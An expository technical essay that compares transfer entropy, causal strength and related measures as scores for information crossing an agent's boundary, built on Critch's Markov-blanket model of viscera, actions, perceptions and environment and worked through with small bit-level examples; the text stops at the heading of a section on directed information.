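# Transfer entropy, directed information and causal information flow as scores for crossing an agent's boundary

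## What a score for boundary crossing has to measure

Transfer entropy, directed information, interventional information flow and causal strength all measure, in bits, how much one thing influences another, and all four are candidates for scoring how well an agent's boundary holds. Thomas Schreiber devised transfer entropy for pairs of time series, and James Massey devised directed information for communication channels with feedback. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined information flow through experiments on a system instead of observations of it. Dominik Janzing and colleagues defined causal strength by asking what would change if someone cut particular causal links.

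An agent here is anything with an inside, an outside and a border through which the two interact, such as a bacterium, a person or a country. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, gives the example of a light shone at someone's face. The light activates the eyes, which send a signal to the brain, but the light never acts on the brain directly. A bacterium's ion channels serve the same purpose, and Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, contrasts this controlled entry with a pierced membrane. Infiltration is influence that enters without passing through the agent's perceptions, and exfiltration is influence that leaves without passing through its actions. The stock example of exfiltration is mind-reading.

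Real boundaries leak. Viruses drift in on the air, and brain waves spread into the fields around the head. The 2025 post *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* argues that the only true physical barrier is the light cone (the limit that the speed of light sets on what can affect what), and that every other boundary has to leak because a sealed agent could neither learn nor communicate. No agent would therefore pass a yes-or-no test for an intact boundary, so a useful score has to measure how much crosses. The most explicit proposal for such a score comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and uses some information theory and causal theory.

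### Bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(X) = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one learns Y.

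Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that learning brings:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If Y is a perfect copy of a fair coin X, their mutual information is 1 bit. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, it falls to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X.

Conditional mutual information is the same drop for someone who already has a third variable Z:

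I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), can be smaller or larger than the plain mutual information, I(X;Y). Let X, Y and Z be three copies of one fair coin toss. X and Y share 1 bit, but someone who knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Now let X and Y be two independent fair coin tosses, and let Z record whether they match. Y alone gives no information about X, but Y and Z together determine it, so I(X;Y) = 0 and I(X;Y|Z) = 1. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) lists among the basic properties that I(X;Y|Z) is never negative and never exceeds the smaller of H(X|Z) and H(Y|Z), the uncertainty left in X and in Y once Z is known.

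Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Relative entropy, D, is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten but is believed to be fair, D is 0.53 bits. If the coin is fair but is believed to land heads nine times in ten, D is 0.74 bits, so relative entropy is not a distance in the everyday sense. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) equals the average relative entropy between the forecast of X that uses both Y and Z and the forecast that uses Z alone.

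### Watching and setting

A causal diagram is a set of variables connected by arrows, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The arrows may not form loops. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging*, once we know a variable's direct causes, no other variable in the diagram gives us more information about it, except its own effects. In the chain from light to eye to brain, for example, once we know the state of the eye, the light gives us no further information about the brain's next state. The eye "screens off" the brain from the light. Statisticians call a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest a Markov blanket.

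A missing arrow thus implies a conditional independence, which one can check by computing a conditional mutual information and seeing whether it is zero. But a network that fits the probabilities need not have arrows that point from causes to effects, since "X influences Y" and "Y influences X" can generate the same table of frequencies.

To tell whether one variable affects another or only shares a cause with it, one has to act. Suppose that air pressure is low on half of all days, that a barometer's needle follows the pressure, and that storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Someone who sees the needle at "low" should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Someone who pushes the needle to "low" should expect one with probability 0.45, the average over all days, because the push breaks the needle's link to the pressure without changing the weather. The computer scientist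 Judea Pearl writes the first probability as P(storm | needle low) and the second as P(storm | do(needle low)). *Causality, mediation and time* describes the do operator as removing the arrows into the variable that someone sets and changing nothing else in the system. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) places seeing and doing on separate rungs of a ladder, with imagining what would have happened on a third.

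### Critch's four-part world

The relevant definition of a boundary comes from Critch's (2022) post *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch wrote it with eight AI alignment problems in mind, including confining an AI system to a few restricted output channels, but it applies to anything that persists in a changing world.

Critch describes the whole world as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The state W at each moment includes every detail of the world. He splits W into four parts. The viscera V are the system's interior. The active boundary A consists of the boundary features that the viscera mostly control, which can be read as actions. The passive boundary P consists of the boundary features that the environment mostly controls, which can be read as perceptions. The environment E is everything else. Together, the four parts must cover all of W without overlapping,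 but they need not be regions of space.

Between one time step and the next there are sixteen possible direct influences among the four parts. Critch's scheme rules out four.

| From (now) | to V (next) | to A (next) | to P (next) | to E (next) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| A | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| P | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
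| E | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

The two corner entries, from E to V and from V to E, are the obvious ones. The other two are less obvious. A stranger who grabs someone's arm and moves it acts from E on A, which counts as infiltration even though the victim's brain is untouched. If we assign the retina to P, a brain that retunes its own retina without any outward movement acts from V on P, which counts as exfiltration even though nothing has left the body.

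The scheme resembles an earlier one from active inference, a theory of living systems that goes back to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Active inference also divides the boundary into sensory and active parts, and *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) gives the same prohibitions, that internal processes do not directly influence sensory ones and external processes do not directly influence active ones. Critch came across the resemblance after his second draft and welcomed it, but he rejects the further assumption that a living system minimises its own surprise.

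Not everybody accepts the division of the boundary into A and P. In the comments under Critch's post, Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, argued that some features will belong to both sides or to neither. He suggested defining A as the smallest part that carries all the information flowing out of the viscera and P as the smallest part that carries all the information flowing in from the environment, so the two could overlap. Critch replied that each feature could go to whichever side controls more of it, using the Shapley value (a rule from game theory for dividing up credit). Garrabrant still found a forced split too approximate. The scores below take some split as given, and a different split produces different numbers.

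### The two scores

Critch does not expect the forbidden arrows to be entirely absent, so he measures how far reality departs from the diagram:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (V,A)ₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (P,E)ₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Here φ is the world distribution, meaning the probabilities of the different histories the world might have. The choice of φ is itself a matter of dispute. It is convenient to write X for the inner block (V, A) and S for the whole system (V, A, P). The infiltration at a single step is then I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Sₜ), which is a form of transfer entropy, and in terms of uncertainty it is

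H(Xₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Eₜ)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next interior and the next action, given the system's full present state. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the environment's present state is also known. If knowing the environment's state improves the forecast, something must have travelled inward by a route other than the boundary.

The score conditions on Vₜ and Aₜ because a system retains information from its past. A person who learned yesterday that it was raining may act on that today, and without conditioning on Vₜ, the correlation between today's wet streets and today's umbrella would look like a crossing. Conditioning on Pₜ discounts ordinary perception, so the score does not change when the viscera take up, on the next step, information about the outside that the senses already hold.

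Because the score discounts influence that passes through P, a zero means only that any outside influence took that route, not that it was harmless. A poisoned meal that someone tastes and swallows, or a lie that someone hears and believes, may do all its harm through P. One commenter on Lakin's post made this point about hijacking, saying that it does not help much to know that an attacker must come through the attack surface (the channels a system leaves open) and cannot use a side channel.

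Exfiltration, the mirror image of infiltration, is the number of bits that the viscera add to a forecast of the next perceptions and environment, given the current actions, perceptions and environment. Conditioning on Aₜ excludes ordinary action, because Aₜ already contains whatever the system is expressing to the environment, and conditioning on Eₜ excludes information that the environment already contains.

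Each formula gives one number per time step, and the aggregator, Agg, combines them into one. Critch leaves the choice of Agg open and mentions averaging, discounted averaging and the maximum. This choice can matter more than anything else in the formula. If a boundary leaks 1 bit at one step out of a hundred and nothing at the others, the maximum is 1 and the plain average is 0.01. A discounted average that gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before is 0.1 if the leak comes at the first step and about 0.000003 if it comes at the last. An average suits slow seepage, but over a long life it is close to useless for detecting a breach that can kill the system in one step. The maximum is safer for such breaches.

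### Why zero infiltration makes a decision rule exact

Critch wants to describe a system as something that makes decisions. He counts as a decision rule any function that takes the present values (v, a, p) and returns probabilities for the next interior and action, such as a neural network or a procedure that updates beliefs and picks an acceptable option. No such rule takes e as an input, but the real probabilities of the next interior and action, T(x′ | v, a, p, e), may depend on e. A decision rule is therefore an approximation, and infiltration measures the smallest error that any such rule can have.

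To see why, let q(x′ | v, a, p) be the forecast obtained by averaging T over the environments that accompany (v, a, p). Because conditional mutual information is an average relative entropy, the infiltration at a step equals the average of D(T‖q) over the possible situations. Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so if the infiltration is zero, T equals q in every situation that can occur. Since q depends only on v, a and p, it is then a decision rule that describes the system exactly. Conversely, if some rule without e among its inputs matches T everywhere, learning e cannot improve the forecast, so the infiltration is zero.

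The same algebra covers imperfect boundaries. For any decision rule r,

average D(T‖r) = infiltration + average D(q‖r)

The second term on the right measures the error due to a poor choice of r, and a better choice can reduce it to zero. The first term doesn't depend on r, so if half a bit per step infiltrates, every decision rule for that system has an error of at least half a bit per step. Average relative entropy is one of two error measures that Critch suggests. The other, the Wasserstein distance, requires a distance between states. For the outward direction, a "situation rule" predicts the next perceptions and environment from a, p and e, and it can be exact when exfiltration is zero.

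Critch requires an exact rule to match the world at every combination of v, a, p and e, whereas the score covers only combinations to which φ gives some probability. A cell with no defence against a toxin therefore scores zero for that toxin if φ gives no probability to histories in which the toxin appears. Both scores also miss one kind of link. A single random event that hits the viscera and the environment in the same step, such as a burst of radiation, is not present in Vₜ or Eₜ beforehand, so both scores can be zero even though the two sides change together.

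### A sensor and a wire

The smallest useful example has one bit in each of the four parts. At every tick the environment tosses a fresh fair coin, Eₜ. The sensor stores the result one tick later, the viscera copy the sensor a tick after that, and the action copies the viscera:

Pₜ₊₁ = Eₜ, Vₜ₊₁ = Pₜ, Aₜ₊₁ = Vₜ

A coin that lands at tick 0 reaches the sensor at tick 1, the viscera at tick 2 and the action at tick 3. Every bit in the system comes from outside, so in a loose sense the environment controls it completely. But the infiltration is zero, because the next inner block Xₜ₊₁ is (Pₜ, Vₜ), and Sₜ determines both. So H(Xₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) = 0, and once Sₜ is known, the environment provides no further information about Xₜ₊₁.

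Adding a wire from the environment straight into the viscera gives them a second cell, whose value at tick t+1 is Eₜ. Someone who knows Sₜ can still predict the first cell and the action, but not the second cell, because Eₜ is a new coin flip that has not yet reached the sensor. H(Xₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) is therefore 1 bit. For someone who also knows Eₜ, the uncertainty is 0. The infiltration is 1 − 0 = 1 bit at every tick, so the average, the discounted average and the maximum all equal 1.

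The reason for conditioning on P becomes clear when the fresh coins are replaced with a bit that keeps its value from one tick to the next nine times in ten. In the world without the wire, the viscera at t+1 hold Eₜ₋₁, which agrees with Eₜ nine times in ten, so the unconditional mutual information between the environment and the next interior is 0.53 bits. All of this comes from ordinary perception, so conditioning on Pₜ removes it, and the infiltration is again exactly 0.

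With the wire restored, the infiltration is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for fresh coin flips. The wire still copies the environment's bit faithfully at every tick, but the sensor's slightly older reading already provides most of that information, and the score counts only the remainder. If the environment's bit never changed, the score would be 0 even with the wire in place.

The outward case works the same way. In the example with fresh coins and no wire, suppose the environment gains a probe, a cell that copies the viscera at each tick. The exfiltration is then 1 bit, because the probe gets the viscera's bit at the same tick as the action does, one tick before the environment could have read it off the action. If the environment also keeps a log of its own past tosses, the exfiltration is 0, because the viscera's bit is an old toss that the log already contains.

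The length of a tick also matters. Suppose we look at the first world, with fresh coins and no wire or probe, only on every second tick. In two ticks a coin passes from the environment through the sensor into the viscera, so the interior at the next look holds Eₜ, while Sₜ holds only older tosses. The infiltration is now 1 bit, although nothing has bypassed the sensor, because the coin passed through it between two looks. Critch mentions the resolution of the time steps as a parameter that one could add later and does not think it crucial. That may be right for the bare definition of a boundary, but the resolution is plainly crucial for the number. Anyone who measures a real system has to sample it fast enough to observe a perception while it is still in the sensor.

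### What any score has to settle

Direction is the easiest requirement to overlook, because the mutual information between V and E is the same whichever of them produced it. Critch gets a direction by pairing an earlier source with a later target and scoring inward and outward crossings separately. Garrabrant commented that he had been treating the separation of inside from outside as symmetric, though he knew this was a mistake, and that the post had shown him how much the mistake mattered.

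A score can also measure either the influence that occurs or the influence that could occur. The wire in the unchanging world carries nothing new and scores 0, but it would carry a full bit if the weather varied. The 0 is enough for someone who wants to know whether a system is being interfered with, but an engineer certifying the wall needs to measure possible influence, because an open channel is a defect even when nothing passes through it.

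A score also depends on whether it uses observed probabilities or interventions. Critch's formulas use only observed probabilities, which does little harm within his framework because W contains everything and so leaves no hidden cause, but real records are incomplete. Suppose the observer's record of the slow-weather world without the wire omits the sensor. The observer then finds that I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ) is 0.21 bits and concludes that something has bypassed the senses. An experimenter who flipped Eₜ by hand would find that the next interior did not change at all. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) describes the same problem in simulated dynamics, where transfer entropy pointed to a one-way influence of X on Y when, over longer timescales, an unobserved third variable was driving both. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier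 and Prokopenko, 2008) argues that researchers have often confused information transfer, which transfer entropy measures by observation, with causal effect, which calls for intervention.

An observational score needs a record of all four parts that is long enough to estimate the probabilities. With one bit in each part there are 16 combinations to cover, and with ten bits in each there are about a trillion. A score based on setting variables needs either experiments or a causal diagram. According to *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, the diagram must specify every path between the cause and the outcome, including common causes. Experiments may be feasible with a bacterium in a dish, but they mostly aren't with a person or a country. In those cases the observer has to rely on partial records and an assumed diagram, and risks errors like the 0.21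 bits above.

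## Transfer entropy: what the environment's past adds to prediction

Critch's infiltration score closely resembles transfer entropy, which researchers had already been computing from time series for about twenty years. Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) to estimate how much information passes in each direction between two signals recorded at the same time, such as a sleeper's heart rate and breathing rate.

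### Why a time lag is not enough

Mutual information has no direction, so researchers before Schreiber often added a time lag. They measured how much the source's current state reveals about the target's state one step later, then repeated the measurement with source and target swapped. The lag helps, but it does not distinguish information that one process sends to the other from information that both already have from a shared history or input.

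Lagged mutual information can be positive between two systems that don't affect each other, because it ignores the target's own past. For example, two lamps might switch between on and off at every tick, after a single coin toss decided whether both started on or both started off. Neither lamp affects the other, but each lamp's present state determines the other's next state, so the lagged mutual information is 1 bit in both directions. The first lamp's present state is already enough to predict its next one, so looking at the second lamp adds nothing.

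Schreiber found the same pattern in a simulated row of 100 sites, each following a simple chaotic rule and influenced only by the neighbour on one side. At a coupling strength of about 0.18, the row settled into a state that alternated in time and space, where the lagged mutual information was 1 bit but the transfer entropy was zero. The transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. Lagged mutual information can also miss a real influence. In a similar row with a different rule and only one recorded bit per site, the lagged mutual information was zero in both directions, but the transfer entropy along the coupling grew with the square of the coupling strength.

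### The definition

Call the source F and the target G. Transfer entropy from F to G is

T(F→G) = Σ p(gₙ₊₁, gₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, fₙ⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [ p(gₙ₊₁ | gₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, fₙ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(gₙ₊₁ | gₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

where gₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the target's last k states, fₙ⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the source's last l states, and the sum runs over all their combinations.

The denominator in the formula is the probability of the target's next state given only its own past, and the numerator is the probability given the source's past as well. Transfer entropy is the average relative entropy between these two forecasts, so it is zero exactly when the source's past adds nothing to the prediction. It is also the number of extra bits per step needed to encode the target's states with a code that ignores the source. Because it equals the conditional mutual information I(Gₙ₊₁ ; Fₙ⁽ˡ⁾ | Gₙ⁽ᵏ⁾), *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) says that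 it is "not an entropy but an information".

The choice of k matters a great deal. Suppose that a target repeats whatever it did two ticks ago, and that a recorder stores the target's previous state but has no effect on anything. With k = 1, the recorder's contents appear to add 1 bit to the forecast, because the target's present state alone does not reveal its previous one. With k = 2, the transfer entropy is 0. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* therefore recommends letting k grow without limit in principle, while accepting that any real calculation must use a finite k. Schreiber usually preferred l = 1 to save computation.

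If both processes respond to a known third one, Schreiber proposes adding the third one's state to the conditions of both forecasts, because the results are otherwise hard to interpret. In the record of a patient with sleep apnea, he found that transfer entropy was higher from heart rate to breathing rate than in the other direction over a wide range of measurement scales, whereas lagged mutual information was almost the same in both directions. He acknowledged that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger.

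### Granger causality

Economists had an older test with the same logic. A series F "Granger-causes" a series G, after the economist Clive Granger, if a linear forecast of G that uses the past of both has a smaller error variance than one that uses only the past of G. The usual measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances. Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009), proved that for jointly Gaussian variables this measure equals transfer entropy up to a factor of 2:

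T(F→G) = ½ log₂ (error variance without F / error variance with F)

For Gaussian variables, the transfer entropy is half a bit if adding the source halves the variance of the prediction error, and 1 bit if it cuts the variance to a quarter, because the entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on the logarithm of its variance. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) extends this relation to several variables at once and to forecasts that also use a third process.

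This gives a way to estimate infiltration with little computation when a system is roughly linear and its noise roughly Gaussian. One regresses the next interior and action on the system's present state, repeats the regression with the environment's state included, and compares the prediction errors. Outside the Gaussian case, nonzero Granger causality still implies nonzero transfer entropy, but a linear test can miss influence that transfer entropy detects. Suppose the environment is a fresh fair coin toss at each step, and the next interior is 1 if the toss differs from the present interior and 0 otherwise. Both regression coefficients are then zero, although the transfer entropy is one bit.

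The Gaussian formula also shows what correlation between source and target does to the score. Let Gₙ₊₁ = aGₙ + bFₙ + noise, where F has variance 1, the noise has variance σ², and Fₙ and Gₙ have correlation ρ. Then

T(F→G) = ½ log₂ (1 + b²(1 − ρ²)/σ²)

With b and σ both equal to 1, the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits when the two are uncorrelated, 0.13 bits when ρ is 0.9 and 0.014 bits when ρ is 0.99. The mechanism that carries F into G is the same in all three cases. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) treats this loss as a penalty that applies to both measures. The same loss explains why the wire into the viscera scored lower in slow weather than with fresh coin tosses.

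### Critch's score as a one-step transfer entropy

The infiltration at time t, I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Sₜ), is a transfer entropy from the environment to the inner block with k = l = 1 and the perceptions added to the conditions. A longer source history would not change its value, because Critch's world is a Markov chain. Given the present state of all four parts, the environment's earlier states don't improve the prediction.

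Lengthening the system's history does change the score. Write S≤ₜ for the system's whole record up to time t and S<ₜ for the record before t. The full-history transfer entropy is

T_full = H(Xₜ₊₁ | S≤ₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | S≤ₜ, E≤ₜ)

By the Markov property, the last term equals H(Xₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Eₜ), which is also the last term of Critch's score. Subtracting one score from the other leaves H(Xₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | S≤ₜ), so

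infiltration at t = T_full + I(Xₜ₊₁ ; S<ₜ | Sₜ)

The extra term is a conditional mutual information, which is never negative, so the one-step score is always at least as large as the full-history score. Exfiltration works the same way, with the viscera as the source and the past of (A, P, E) in place of the past of S.

The extra term is positive when the system's earlier states help predict its next state even given its present one. In a Markov world, this can only happen because the earlier states carry information about Eₜ. Typically, those states left a trace in the environment that now influences the system.

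The one-step score suits Critch's purpose better, because his decision rules take only the present v, a and p. A full-history score of zero guarantees only that some rule that uses the system's entire past would describe the system exactly, and the system may no longer hold a record of that past. The one-step score also needs far less data. A five-tick history of a three-bit system can take 32,768 values, and Schreiber warned that conditioning on many variables "poses immense numerical problems".

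Infiltration also fits into a larger account of where the next inner block comes from. Expanding the entropy of Xₜ₊₁ one condition at a time gives

H(Xₜ₊₁) = I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ) + I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Pₜ | Xₜ) + I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Sₜ) + H(Xₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Eₜ)

The terms are what the interior and action retain, what they newly take from perception, what infiltrates, and what is pure chance. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* divides up the next state of a cell in a similar way. In the world with fresh coins, a sensor and no wire, the next inner block contains 2 bits, one retained and one perceived. With the wire added, it contains 3 bits, one infiltrated and two retained. The perception term is zero because the wire delivered each toss one tick before the sensor did, so an infiltrating channel can make a legitimate one look useless.

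### Conditioning on the senses

Critch's conditioning on Pₜ, which keeps ordinary perception out of the score, has a counterpart in work on networks of coupled oscillators. Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, simulated a chain in which the first oscillator drives the second and the second drives the third. The transfer entropy from the first to the third was positive even though no direct link connects them. They proposed causation entropy, which conditions on whichever other processes the researcher chooses:

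C(Q→R | K) = H(Rₜ₊₁ | Kₜ) − H(Rₜ₊₁ | Kₜ, Qₜ)

The causation entropy from the first oscillator to the third, conditional on the second and third, was close to zero. This matches an agent behind its boundary if the environment is the first link, the senses the second and the inner block the third. Infiltration at one step is exactly the causation entropy from E to X, conditional on X and P.

An observer who scores parts of the environment separately can find positive transfer entropy from a part that does not influence the agent. Sun and Bollt also built a network in which an oscillator X takes input from Y but none from Z, even indirectly. When the coupling was strong, the transfer entropy from Z to X was still positive, because X depended mostly on Y's last state, which depended mostly on X's state one tick before that, and Z's state reflected that same earlier state of X. *Causal Network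 Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) likewise found that in tree-shaped Gaussian networks, transfer entropy without appropriate conditioning indicates many links that do not exist. Critch's score avoids this error by treating the whole environment as a single source, but the error can return when someone divides the environment into parts and scores them one at a time.

### Two sides that copy each other

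The best-known counterexample to transfer entropy is in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006). In its boundary version, the viscera and the environment hold one bit each, and the actions and perceptions never change. At each tick the viscera copy the environment's bit and the environment copies the viscera's, so everything that enters or leaves the system bypasses the boundary. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) adds noise, so that each copy is wrong with probability e.

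The world then consists of two separate chains, V₀, E₁, V₂, E₃, … and E₀, V₁, E₂, V₃, …. Suppose a separate fair coin sets the first bit of each chain, and let h(e) be the entropy of a bit that takes one value with probability e.

Vₜ and Vₜ₊₁ belong to different chains, so knowing Vₜ leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about Vₜ₊₁. Knowing Eₜ as well leaves only the uncertainty about whether the copy went wrong, which is h(e). The one-step score is therefore 1 − h(e).

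The full history includes Vₜ₋₁, which is two copying steps before Vₜ₊₁ in the same chain. These two bits differ if exactly one of the two copies was wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). The uncertainty about Vₜ₊₁ given the system's past is h(2e(1 − e)), so the full-history transfer entropy is h(2e(1 − e)) − h(e).

| Copying error e | Full-history transfer entropy | Predictable from the system's own past | One-step score |
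|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.860 | 0.919 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column is the extra term I(Xₜ₊₁ ; S<ₜ | Sₜ), which accounts for the difference between the two scores in each row, apart from rounding. The full-history score peaks at about 0.21 bits, when roughly one copy in eight is wrong, and then falls as the copying becomes more faithful. It approaches zero as the outside gains perfect control of the inside, which makes it useless as an alarm. The one-step score doesn't have this problem, and in this world it equals the causal strength that Janzing and colleagues propose as a replacement for transfer entropy.

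Full-history and one-step transfer entropy treat a bit that leaves the system and comes back differently. The full-history calculation counts the viscera's bit as the system's own memory when it returns, because it has only spent one tick in the environment. Lizier and Prokopenko similarly describe cells that store information in their neighbours and retrieve it a few steps later. Counting returned information as memory is a reasonable way to describe how a system computes, but it makes for a poor security measure. An intruder could reset a guard at will by recording the guard's state of mind and later writing it back into the guard's brain, bypassing the senses. The full-history transfer entropy of a perfect replay is zero, because the guard's own past predicts it. The one-step score counts the replay in full, provided that the guard's present state carries no information about the old one.

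The gap is wider in a Gaussian version that Janzing and colleagues also analyse. Each side holds a number with variance 1, and each copy adds noise with standard deviation ε. The full-history transfer entropy stays at about half a bit however small the noise is, while the one-step score is log₂(1/ε), which is 3.3 bits at ε = 0.1 and grows without limit as ε shrinks.

The one-step score also fails under a different starting condition. Let e be 0 and let one coin toss set both V₀ and E₀, so that every variable holds the same bit forever. Each side still copies the other at every tick, so flipping the environment's bit from outside would change the viscera one tick later. But knowing Vₜ is enough to predict Vₜ₊₁ with certainty, so Eₜ adds nothing and the one-step score is 0. Janzing and colleagues admit that the example is "somewhat unfair", since no number of observations could distinguish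 this world from one in which the two sides never interact.

Even a little noise eventually restores the score. If e is 0.01 and both chains start from the same bit, the one-step score is 0 at the first tick, but it rises to about 0.58 bits after ten ticks and about 0.92 bits after a hundred, as the chains drift apart. Someone who observes only the first few ticks would still badly underestimate the crossing. Synchronised systems in general have the same problem. Sun and Bollt found that when two coupled oscillators synchronise, the transfer entropy falls to zero in both directions, because each oscillator's own past already contains everything the other could add.

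### The exclusive-or objection

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) argue in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy does not always measure information flow, which they define as information in the target that one can attribute solely to the source's past. Their two examples both use exclusive or, written ⊕, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match.

In one example, translated into boundary terms, the environment tosses a fresh coin at every tick and flips the interior's bit whenever the coin shows heads, so that Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ ⊕ Eₜ. The transfer entropy from E to V is 1 bit. The toss and the interior's past together determine the next interior bit, but neither alone gives any information about it. Transfer entropy conditions on V's past, but one could just as well condition on the toss and credit the whole bit to V's past, so the paper concludes that transfer entropy overestimates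 the flow from E.

In the other example, two independent processes jointly determine a third, so that Zₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ⊕ Yₜ, where X is a stream of coin tosses. The transfer entropies from X to Z and from Y to Z are both 0, although X and Y together determine Z completely, so transfer entropy underestimates influence here. The causation entropy from each source, conditional on the other, is 1 bit. Adding the two gives 2 bits of supposed flow into Z, which holds only 1 bit.

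James and colleagues explain both results with the partial information decomposition, which divides the information two inputs give about an output into four parts. Redundant information is available from either input, each input's unique information is available only from that input, and synergistic information is available only from both together. Transfer entropy conditions on the target's past, which removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part, so it equals the source's unique information plus the synergy between the source and the target's past. In the coin-flipping example, the unique information is 0 bits and the synergy is 1 bit.

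For boundaries, the second example is easy to handle. If X and Y both belong to the environment, Critch's score treats them as a single source and gives an infiltration into Z of 1 bit, without attributing it to X or Y. Treating the inputs as one source also removes milder errors that Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, calculated for all sixteen logic gates with two inputs. For an AND gate with fair and independent inputs, the transfer entropy from each input is 0.31 bits. The output has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the two separate scores together miss 0.19 bits. With both inputs as one source, the score is the full 0.81 bits.

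The coin-flipping example is harder, because there the synergy is between the inside and the outside. I still think the objection has little force against a boundary score. If one counted only unique information, as James and colleagues suggest for measuring flow, an environment that scrambled one bit of someone's interior at every tick would score 0. But the outside determines whether the inside changes, which is what a defender wants to know, so the score should include this joint influence. James and colleagues also acknowledged in 2016 that researchers had no broadly accepted way to quantify unique information.

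Part of the criticism does apply to boundaries. The split shows that conditioning discards redundant information, meaning whatever the interior gets from the environment that the system's present state also provides. This is why the wire scores low in slow weather and the two sides that share one bit score zero. The weakness of transfer entropy for boundaries is therefore that it leaves out redundancy, while the synergy in the objection is harmless.

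How often exclusive-or logic occurs in practice matters to anyone who scores the parts of an environment separately. To test this, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved small artificial brains made of two-input logic gates, with 100 populations for detecting motion and 100 for locating sounds. Perfect circuits emerged in 98 of the motion runs and 71 of the sound runs. Transfer entropy sometimes missed connections in these circuits and sometimes indicated connections that did not exist, and the extent of the errors depended strongly on the task. The error rates may not hold for real nervous systems, because the brains were artificial and used a restricted set of gates.

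### Predicting and causing

The main defence of transfer entropy is that critics fault it for not measuring causal effect, when it was only meant to measure predictive transfer, a distinction drawn by Lizier and Prokopenko. On this view, zero is the correct value in the perfect copying world, because the environment's past adds nothing to a forecast based on the viscera's own past. Lizier and Prokopenko found that the two quantities also differ in cellular automata, where regular background patterns showed strong causal effects and almost no transfer. Critics such as James and colleagues object to calling transfer entropy flow, but not to using it as a measure of reduced uncertainty about one series given another.

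The defence succeeds on its own terms, but Schreiber caused part of the confusion. He wrote that transfer entropy can "detect the directed exchange of information between two systems", and he described the zero transfer entropy against the direction of coupling as "reflecting the causality in the system". A reader could easily take that as a causal claim. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* is sceptical of the causal reading because these measures seem to ignore confounding by hidden common causes, although a paper linking directed information to causal diagrams made its author less confident of this.

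Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first using interventions, where possible, to establish which variables influence the target, then using transfer entropy to measure how much information those variables transfer. Critch's diagram already specifies which influences the boundary permits, so someone applying his score needs interventions mainly to check that a forbidden influence is absent when the score is zero.

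Whether the defence is good enough for a boundary depends on what the score is for. Infiltration is the smallest average error that any decision rule can achieve, so predictive transfer is the right quantity for predicting an agent's behaviour. In the world where one coin toss sets both sides, the rule "keep your present bit" describes the viscera perfectly on every history that can occur, and the score of 0 is accurate. But the rule fails the first time anything changes the environment's bit, so the 0 is not evidence that outsiders cannot change the interior.

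## Directed information: totals for an interaction with feedback

Transfer entropy is a rate, in bits per step. An agent's interaction with its environment has a beginning and an end, and influence runs both ways throughout, because the agent's actions change what it perceives next. Directed information gives the total for such an interaction by summing the information that one sequence so far provides about each next symbol of another.

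### From dialogues to channels

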